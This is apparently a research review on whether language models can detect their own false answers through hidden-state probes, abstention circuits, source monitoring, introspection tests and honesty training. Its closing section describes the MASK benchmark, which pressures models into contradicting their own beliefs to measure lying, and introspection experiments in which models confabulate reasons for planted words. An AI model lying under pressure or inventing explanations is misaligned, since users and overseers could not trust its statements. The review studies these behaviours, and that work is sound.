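
A monitor could do more if it worked during recall instead of after it. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced while reasoning, over 100 attempts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably led to both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, which would explain much of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

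They then estimated how accurate a system would be if it used only the attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are modest, but they come from extra right answers and not from declining to answer. The checker used web search, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could check the facts using only its own internal states.

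## Whether models can internally tell recall from invention

To check its own answers without a search engine, a model would need some internal sign of which ones it had recalled and which it had made up. Researchers have looked for such a sign in models' hidden states, which might carry information about familiarity (whether the model has stored much about the person or thing in the question), readiness to answer (whether the model is about to answer or decline), or truth (whether the answer is right). There is good evidence for the first two, mostly from small models. The evidence for truth is mixed, and several studies from autumn 2026 found that hidden states add little to what one could predict without them.

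### How researchers look for a signal

The usual tool is a probe. Researchers ask a model many questions, record its hidden state just before each answer, and mark the answers right or wrong. They train the probe to predict the marks from the hidden states, then test it on new questions. If it predicts well, the hidden states contain information correlated with being right.

A probe may be detecting something trivial, such as a year mentioned in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether a question concerned something that happened after the model's training data ended. The probe was right 98.2% of the time, but a classifier given only the wording of the question was right about 95% of the time, largely because nearly all the questions about later events named a year. The model also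 answered more of those questions incorrectly, so a probe for correct answers could score well just by detecting the year. A fairer test would measure how much a probe improves on a prediction from the question alone, a comparison that Kazei notes most earlier studies left out.

Even if a probe passes this test, the model may not use the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and see how the answer changes. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful studies also try random changes of the same size.

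### Familiar names

The clearest early evidence concerned names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then analyzed the models' hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state as a combination of a few features out of thousands.

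Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name. In the smaller model, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the main "known" feature, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the main "unknown" one. The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers.

The researchers confirmed that these features affect what the model does by strengthening them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller model's chat version made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. All the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

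The features came from the base model, before it was post-trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have used a familiarity signal that already existed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a monitor.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A "can't answer" response is active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates "known answer" features that switch this default off. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

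The same mechanism can cause errors without any intervention. If a model recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person, familiarity may switch off the default, and the model makes something up. Adam Kalai could be such a case, since his name appears on many papers that don't mention his birthday.

Not every model declines by default. Qwen3-1.7B didn't correctly answer 549 of Kazei's 784 questions. It declined only 147 of these, all about events after its training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about such events that it couldn't answer correctly. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so whether a model declines by default probably depends more on its post-training than on how much it knows.

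### False answers about familiar subjects

A model may have information about a person but lack a particular fact about them. In the Obama example from Cheang and colleagues, the model wrongly gives his birthplace as Chicago because it draws on a real link between him and the city. (Their matching example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught law there.) They contrast this with Brenda Johnston, about whom a model has stored nothing useful. It may say that she was born in Portland, but only because Portland is a plausible birthplace.

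To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave 12,293 short prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then blocked the attention that carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of possible next words, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A large change means the answer depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They call wrong answers associated hallucinations if the change was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated hallucinations otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because some correct answers also fall below it.

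They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. These are the AUROCs:

| What the detector used | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
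| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated ones. Page views identified unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success may come from recognizing obscure subjects.

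The hidden states suggest why. When little information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, the hidden state there mostly reflects the question's template, so unassociated hallucinations have similar hidden states. The hidden states for correct answers and associated hallucinations vary with the subject, and these two groups overlap.

Associated hallucinations matter most for popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the subjects with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated. A monitor that blocked every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would let through 52 right answers and 14 wrong ones for every 100 questions about these popular subjects, so 79% of the answers it let through would be right.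 To do much better, it would have to catch associated hallucinations too.

Training a model to decline runs into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. But it refused only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about as often as it refused questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on associated hallucinations hardly helped, as it still refused only 33% of new ones. People have similar trouble with word lists, and can seldom reject the missing theme word even when they scrutinize their memories more closely.

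These experiments used short factual prompts. Cheang and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering, or ask models to state their confidence. They recommend checking facts against outside sources, because hidden states contain little that a monitor could use to detect associated hallucinations.

### Signals to abstain that come too late

A model may also carry a sign that it shouldn't answer and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens. A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Unsure", from all the others. For a question x, they define the margin as

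Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, which made its top answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as its top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

One study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that nobody can settle, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing, along with answerable questions of each kind. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions were answerable. Yet the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best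 model to 41% in the worst.

Each attention head and MLP adds something to the final hidden state, so one can write the margin as a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the individual components. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The term κ covers everything else.

The researchers looked for the components that matter by giving each one an adjustable gate and training the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. Some gates stayed closed in the first case, and others stayed open in the second. The components behind these gates, typically about 5% of the total, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit.

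Within this circuit, the components that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. When the model eventually abstains, the margin in favour of answering still grows over about the first 80% of the layers, then falls sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, then falls too little for the model to abstain.

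Amplifying the late components by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousand times didn't stop every unsupported answer.

The components that promote answering evidently also carry some of the information about whether a question has an answer, so the two groups do not simply oppose each other. When the researchers removed these components, far more abstentions turned into answers (31.7%) than answers into abstentions (3.4%). The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

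Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions to decide when the model should abstain. It made the right decision for 81.4% of questions, averaged over the ten models, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached about 69%. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states, reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding this circuit.

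Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, as the share of answerable questions that the system declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The share of unanswerable questions that it answered fell only from about 30% to 25%, assuming the tests contained equal numbers of both kinds, as the figures imply. The classifier also improved results by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

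All of these questions either had no answer or lacked the text needed to answer them. The question about Kalai's birthday does have an answer, but the model doesn't have it. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions like this.

Kazei found that readiness to answer also shows up in models' internal states. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of those states was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the question's wording at telling whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. The advantage was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was within the noise on the same questions but 18 to 25 points on two other question sets.

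Changing this signal affected how a reply began more than what the model knew. Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden state towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. With the strongest push, every reply opened like one of the model's refusals, usually with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but 70% went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without pushing its hidden state, had about the same effect. A strong push away from refusal left 93% of the model's correct answers correct. It also made the model attempt most of the questions it had declined, but nearly all of those answers were wrong, so suppressing refusals didn't uncover hidden knowledge.

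### Right answers that a model does not select

In other cases, a model seems to have the right answer partway through its computation and then gives a different one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases by testing eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. They examined failures where the model's top choice was not the first token of the right answer. To check whether that token was present earlier, they applied the model's final output step to hidden states from its middle layers, as if the model had to answer early.

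They called the right answer readable if its first token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. By this method, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures. Two other methods, which trained a decoder on separate questions, gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A decoder trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. The three methods detected real information about the right answer, but they often picked out different questions, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

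Whether the model actually starts with the right token depends on a second margin:

M = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

In these failures, M is negative or occasionally zero. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state so that its support for the right token matched the typical level in the model's successful answers. The right token then came first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after random edits of the same size. But the complete answer was right in only 30.5% to 38% of them.

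The edit acted on one token, but most answers contain several, so it rarely restored the whole answer. The model computed the remaining tokens from later hidden states that the edit did not control. Different names can also share a first token. If the right author is John Steinbeck, for example, a model pushed to begin with "John" could still write "John Grisham".

Readable answers weren't easier to restore either. Among failures with similar margins, the edit recovered the first token less often when the answer was readable. The gap ranged from 7 to 16 percentage points across all eight models, but it was clear in only five. A trace of the right answer in the middle layers therefore doesn't mean that the model nearly gave it.

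This edit can't correct a model in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Another of their experiments is more relevant to improving recall. They found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, then copied a hidden state from the successful version into the failing one about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the first token of the correct answer in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs for each model, but the result fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored. For such errors, better retrieval would help more than a monitor that blocks the answer.

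### Whether hidden states show that an answer is true

A monitor would benefit most from a general signal of truth. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) concluded that models encode information about whether their own outputs are truthful. They trained a classifier on hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer, and it detected errors better than earlier methods. But the signal carried over only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a universal signal of truth.

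Later studies measured how much hidden states improve on predictions made without them. In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that read the hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right at most 3 percentage points better than features of the question, such as its wording, topic and expected difficulty. That difference was within the noise. On obscure facts alone, the probe did slightly worse than those features.

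Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested whether hidden states improve error detection over a stronger baseline, one that combined the question, the text of the answer, the model's token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. When the models had to recall the official codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting invented codes by at most about 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, it raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 once the baseline included the model's full response.

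In the recall test, the code alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for hidden states to improve the prediction. The test is therefore weak evidence that hidden states would add as little on ordinary questions, but it does show that a probe can score very well while adding almost no new information.

If a model's hidden states held private information about what it knows, a probe on its own states should predict its errors better than a probe on another model's states. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found no such advantage in standard tests. However, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so these tests could miss a private signal that helps only on questions where the models' performance differs.

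Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare several attempts at the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the final answer would be right. On 1,164 further questions, simple features of the question and the model's token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe gave the right one the higher score 74% of the time.

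Difficulty can't explain that last result, so the probe had picked up something about the attempt itself. A second language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of that information was also visible in the text. All of Kirin's attempts to use the signal to improve the model's answers failed. The puzzles supplied the facts the model had to reason from, so the result is only indirect evidence about recall.

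Truth may be harder to find in a hidden state than readiness to answer. Kazei points out that declining to answer is something the model itself does, so its computation must encode the decision somewhere. Whether an answer is true also depends on the world, and a model can produce an answer without representing whether it is true. If its training text repeated a mistake, recalling that mistake might look exactly like recalling a fact.

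Nearly all of these studies used models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, and most used models under 15 billion. The one exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that its own developer studied. Outside researchers usually can't examine the hidden states of commercial models. Stronger models might have better signals of truth, but results from a few small models aren't enough to establish whether they do.

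Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B suggest that training may matter more than size. On two sets of trivia questions, the model's hidden states improved predictions of whether its answers were correct by 21 to 25 percentage points over predictions from features of the question alone. A probe trained on one set of questions kept about 81% of its advantage on others, and most of the advantage remained when Kazei left out the questions Llama had declined to answer. The hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a larger model, added only about 6 points on one of the two trivia sets, little more than those of Qwen3-1.7B.

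Kazei's proposed explanation is a step in Llama 3's post-training. Meta's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent step in the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues point out that, according to Gemma 2's report, training data that encouraged refusals made the model more factual. The difference in training may therefore be smaller than Kazei suggests. If the explanation is right, developers can train a model to have a better internal sign of when it is wrong. The evidence so far is a comparison between model families that differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with this step, and compare probes on both.

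## Whether models can tell where information came from

People decide how far to trust a memory partly by judging where it came from. A model might become more truthful in the same way, but for a model "where it came from" can mean three different things: whether the user or the model said something earlier in the conversation, whether an answer came from supplied text or from the weights, and which training document taught the model a fact. Some models can recognize their own words, though often unreliably. Developers can make a model rely more on supplied text, and searching the training data can turn up documents that support an answer. None of this has yet produced a model that reliably remembers where it learned something.

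### Who said it

A model that confuses its own words with the user's can treat its own mistake as something the user told it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tests for this confusion with a task that psychologists use on people. The model received the first word of a pair and had to copy the second word if it was shown, or produce one if it wasn't. It then labeled the second word "external" (given to it) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The pairs came from 36 of the word lists that psychologists use to produce false memories.

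The researchers tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, each size in an ordinary form and a form trained to run at lower numerical precision. The others were Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Llama 4 model that uses only part of its network for each token.

When the models judged each word right after producing it, all six recognized all their own words. This was easy because the prompt showed a blank where the second word would go. They made more mistakes with supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the task was spread over four turns. Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right over four turns.

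Some errors began with miscopied words. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words, and a model that has replaced the user's word with another has some reason to call the result its own. It correctly judged the source of all 53 words it copied correctly. Splitting the task into four turns reduced the miscopied share to 10.4%, but lowered the model's accuracy about the source of correctly copied words to 53.5%.

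In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs and only then judged their sources, later in the same conversation. Ranjan and colleagues ran 4,800 of these conversations. In half of them, the model received messages telling it whether its previous response had been right. Accuracy across the six models was as follows:

| | Supplied words | Model's own words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
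| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models had lost most of their ability to tell the sources apart. The large gap without feedback seems to come mostly from a tendency to answer "external", which the models did for 76% of the supplied words and about 62% of their own. The lower-precision version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words external in 376 of 400 conversations.

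To separate this habit from real discrimination, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of a model's own words that it labels internal, F is the share of supplied words that it labels internal, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model labels both kinds of words internal equally often, d′ is zero. If it labels 84% of its own words and 16% of supplied words internal, d′ is about 2. Without feedback, most of the models scored near zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

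Feedback removed the bias but barely changed average accuracy, and its effects varied widely between models. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.3, while the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34. It had become better at judging sources but tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The lower AUROC probably overstates the problem, because it reflects a difference in confidence between supplied words and the model's own. Among supplied words alone, confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, so it tended to swap the two answers. A model can't do that consistently without some information about the source, so feedback had disrupted its answers without erasing that information.

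People doing similar tasks score well above chance but far from perfectly, and they also tend to mistake imagined words for supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues see this as a parallel, though they compare the patterns only loosely because the human studies used different designs. I think the resemblance is mostly superficial. A closely related word comes to a person's mind easily, so it leaves few traces of effort and is easier to mistake for a supplied word. In the models, accuracy after the delay was almost the same however closely the words were related.

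The models also had less to remember than people do, because earlier turns normally stay in the conversation, marked as the user's or the model's, and a model could in principle check them. However, the researchers kept the software's default limit on conversation length, and if a conversation exceeded it, the model no longer had access to the beginning. The task used only single words, with six models from two families. The study is good evidence that success straight after a word appears doesn't guarantee success later, but weaker evidence about the strongest current models.

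### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model could recognize its own words without looking back if it kept some trace of what it had been about to say. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such a trace in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident.

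He then repeated the test while changing the model's hidden states. To find a pattern that stood for bread, he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. When he added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared, the model accepted "bread" as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of it. A pattern for a different word had less effect, and adding the bread pattern only after the forced word did not make the model accept it more often.

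This experiment is closer to human reality monitoring than the word-pair task, because the model's judgment depended on an earlier internal state as well as the text. The model could also make a similar kind of error. After the experimenter planted a suitable trace, it identified a word it had never chosen as its own and produced a confabulated explanation.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They gave it open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and wrote the first words of its answer themselves, such as "Haggis is". They had told the model to report afterwards whether someone else had written the beginning. On five topics, it assigned the correct verdict a probability between 56% and 99%.

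The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", leaving the answer unchanged. The probability that the model would report that the beginning had been inserted fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. With the opposite swap, they could make the model disown answers it had written, on all eight topics they tried. Both swaps worked even after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored plan only when it has to give a verdict.

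These results support Lindsey's interpretation, but he co-wrote the study, and it used only a few short prompts. The same study found a less direct sign of self-recognition in five models. Each predicted the next token with more certainty when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. Base models didn't show it, so it seems to come from post-training, although nobody had designed the training to produce it.

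Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeating a related experiment of Lindsey's in which the model has to say whether a researcher has altered its hidden states. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the added concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an alteration. In the repeat, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could also detect alterations. But both often reported an alteration when the researchers had left the hidden states alone and only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

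This objection is weaker against the forced-word experiment, because a mismatched pattern is also unusual and had less effect there. It matters more for building a monitor, because a model that can detect only unusual states could miss an invented birthday that fits the question.

Stronger models do not always detect inserted text either. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. The model identified the insertion in only 9% to 35% of cases, though it never labelled its own text as inserted. A more explicit prompt raised detection to 95% for one kind of insertion, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

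### Supplied text or the model's weights

When a user pastes in a document and asks a question, the model can answer from the document, its weights, or both. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a practical test: information influenced an answer if the model gives the answer that the information supports and would not have done so without it. If a note says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the model would have said Canberra anyway, the note supports the answer but did not influence it. A model can therefore cite a document that agrees with its answer and still misreport where the answer came from.

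A model's hidden states contain some information about where its answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could use them to predict whether an answer came mainly from supplied text or from the weights, even in kinds of text it had not been trained on. Models were more likely to make mistakes when they relied on the wrong source, especially when misleading text overrode correct information in the weights. But they still made many errors when they used the right source.

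It is less clear that models can report this information. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to classify how strongly they favoured a stored fact or a text that contradicted it, and concluded that they can. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier for the same task but showed it only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that a conflict existed. The classifier scored 50% and 55% on two versions of the task, each with three possible labels, while Llama 3 70B had scored 46% and 54%. Llama could therefore have done the task by learning which names usually go with which label, without examining its own state.

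Developers can avoid part of the problem by making the model depend less on its weights. Supplied text already reduces this dependence somewhat, but not in a useful way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work in which putting text before the question, relevant or not, made six models stop giving their learned answer in more than 60% of cases. For example, a passage about medieval poetry might stop a model from naming the director of *The Dark Knight*.

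Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to keep facts about named people, places and organizations out of the weights altogether. Their method works like this:

1. Before training, software finds the names in each document and replaces them with labels. "Barack Obama" might become PERSON184 throughout one document and get a different number in another.
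2. The model trains on the masked text. It can learn that people have birthplaces, but it has little chance to link a particular birthplace to Obama.
3. When a user asks a question, the software masks the names in the question and in any supplied text, using the same labels for both.
4. The model answers with labels, and the software puts the names back.

For each masked model, the researchers trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same documents. They then fine-tuned both on each test. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, on LAMA, a collection of simple facts, and SQuAD, a set of reading questions:

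| Test | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA without supporting text | 34.7% | 3.9% |
| LAMA with supporting text | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| SQuAD without supporting text | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| SQuAD with supporting text | 55.9% | 59.8% |

The masked model had lost nearly all of its ability to recall information from its parameters but was somewhat better at using what it read. The researchers gave passages from a Wikipedia search to another pair of models, trained on four times as much text. The masked model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions and declined 19% of the questions, while the ordinary model scored 35.7 and declined 11%. When both models could decide whether to search, the rate of unsupported answers was 21.5% for the ordinary model and 13.2% for the masked one.

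Some of this gain may come from the labels rather than the missing knowledge. A label such as PERSON184 marks a name as a person's, which narrows the possible answers when the question begins with "who". The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Developers of large general-purpose models may be reluctant to remove nearly all knowledge of named people and places.

Masking nearly removes one of the two sources, which makes it easier to judge where information came from but doesn't teach the model to monitor its sources. Similarly, someone with severe amnesia who relies on a diary has few memories to confuse with its contents. Even with masking, the model gave some answers that the passages did not support.

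### Which document taught it

People are often unable to say where they learned a general fact, so a model that could name the training document would be doing better than most people. Developers could train for this by attaching an identifier to each document, an approach called source-aware training. With a fictional singer whose birthday appears in a single magazine profile, it would go as follows:

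1. Developers give every training document an identifier, such as D-4172 for the profile.
2. They train the model on each text with its identifier at the end. To predict "D-4172", the model has to link the identifier to what the profile says.
3. They fine-tune the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers that include the right identifier. This teaches it to give a source when asked.
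4. They test it on questions about the remaining documents. The model has seen those texts and identifiers, but no questions about them, so naming the right document depends on the link from step 2.

The position of the identifier matters because models recall facts less well when a question reverses the order of the original text. A model trained on text that always put "D-4172" before the profile might be able to describe the profile when given the identifier, but not give the identifier when given the birthday. A fact in the middle of a long document could also be only weakly linked to an identifier at the end, so developers might have to repeat the identifier after each passage.

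People usually have to infer where a memory came from, whereas this model would recall a label that someone had attached. The method would also suit rare facts better than common ones. Thousands of documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, so no single document's identifier would be the right answer.

A model can also make up the citation it recalls. It produces "D-4172" the same way it produces a birthday, so if the link is weak, it can generate a different identifier in the right format. LLaMA-2 did something similar when it cited a nonexistent paper on detritivores. Developers could block identifiers that match no document, but the model could then cite a real document that never mentions the singer, and someone would still have to open the document to check.

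A search tool avoids the problem of nonexistent sources because it returns a document the user can read. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) used one to search the public training text of Pythia 12B, an older open model. For each of about 51,000 trivia questions, they looked for a document containing the answer, and another language model judged whether the document was sufficient. If they found none, they treated "I don't know" as the correct response. Human reviewers agreed with the other model's judgments 82.8% of the time.

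Their system, RETAIN, answers a question in three steps. It retrieves the ten passages from the training data that are most similar to the question. A version of Pythia trained for the purpose then judges whether each passage contains enough information to answer. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, it gives the first suitable passage to another trained version of Pythia, which answers the question.

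Kusuma and colleagues report a combined score of 58.6 for RETAIN and 40.1 for R-Tuning, the best of the methods without a search, which trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answer. Their figures work out roughly as follows for every 100 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, told to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know | 30 | 68 | 2 |
| R-Tuning | 39 | 61 | Less than 1 |
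| RETAIN | 52 | 31 | 17 |

RETAIN improved both accuracy and quantity. Only about 5% of the test questions had no answer in the training data, so most of its advantage must come from better answers, and at least 12 of its 17 refusals were on questions whose answers were in that data. On a separate set of 930 questions that nobody can answer, RETAIN declined 87.6%.

The researchers also supplied suitable documents without using the search. The score was 68.3 with documents from Pythia's training data and 60.6 with the documents that came with the trivia questions. The researchers suggest that a document works better if the model has seen it before. But they chose the training documents because another model judged them sufficient to answer the question, so those documents may have been clearer.

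In RETAIN, the search tool finds the sources and Pythia reads them as it would read any other text, so RETAIN does not show that Pythia remembers its sources. Finding a document that contains the answer also does not establish that Pythia learned the fact there. To apply the test of influence from *Did the Model Use That?* to a training document, developers would have to train the model again without that document, which is far more expensive than leaving a note out of a prompt. A supporting document may be enough for a user who wants to check an answer, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know why the model gives a false answer.

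Even a correctly identified source can be wrong. RETAIN's classifier checks whether a passage contains enough information for an answer, not whether the information is true, so a passage that repeats a popular mistake can pass. People learn which sources to trust, and may doubt a story once they remember hearing it from a neighbour who exaggerates. A model with document identifiers would similarly need to learn which of its training documents are reliable, perhaps from how often each one contradicts sources that developers have checked.

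## Whether honesty can be trained separately from accuracy

A model that can't detect which of its answers are wrong can still be honest about which ones it is uncertain of. Developers might therefore train honesty separately and leave the harder work of improving recall for later. To show that honesty is separable from accuracy, they would need to increase it without changing the model's knowledge. The improvement should also extend to situations outside the training and survive later training. There is good evidence that honesty and accuracy can change independently, some evidence that honesty training extends to new situations, and little evidence that its effects last. Honesty training also seems to help least with confabulation, because the model has not detected an error that it could report.

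### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To measure honesty, researchers have to know what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model as believing something if it says so consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. Their test works like this:

1. The researchers ask about a checkable claim in neutral terms, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
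2. They give the model a prompt that a person has written to create a reason for saying something false, for example in a press statement.
3. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If the model said one thing when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure, it lied.

The poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so the possible results are:

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
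|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |
| Varies | Either | No belief | Not counted as a lie |

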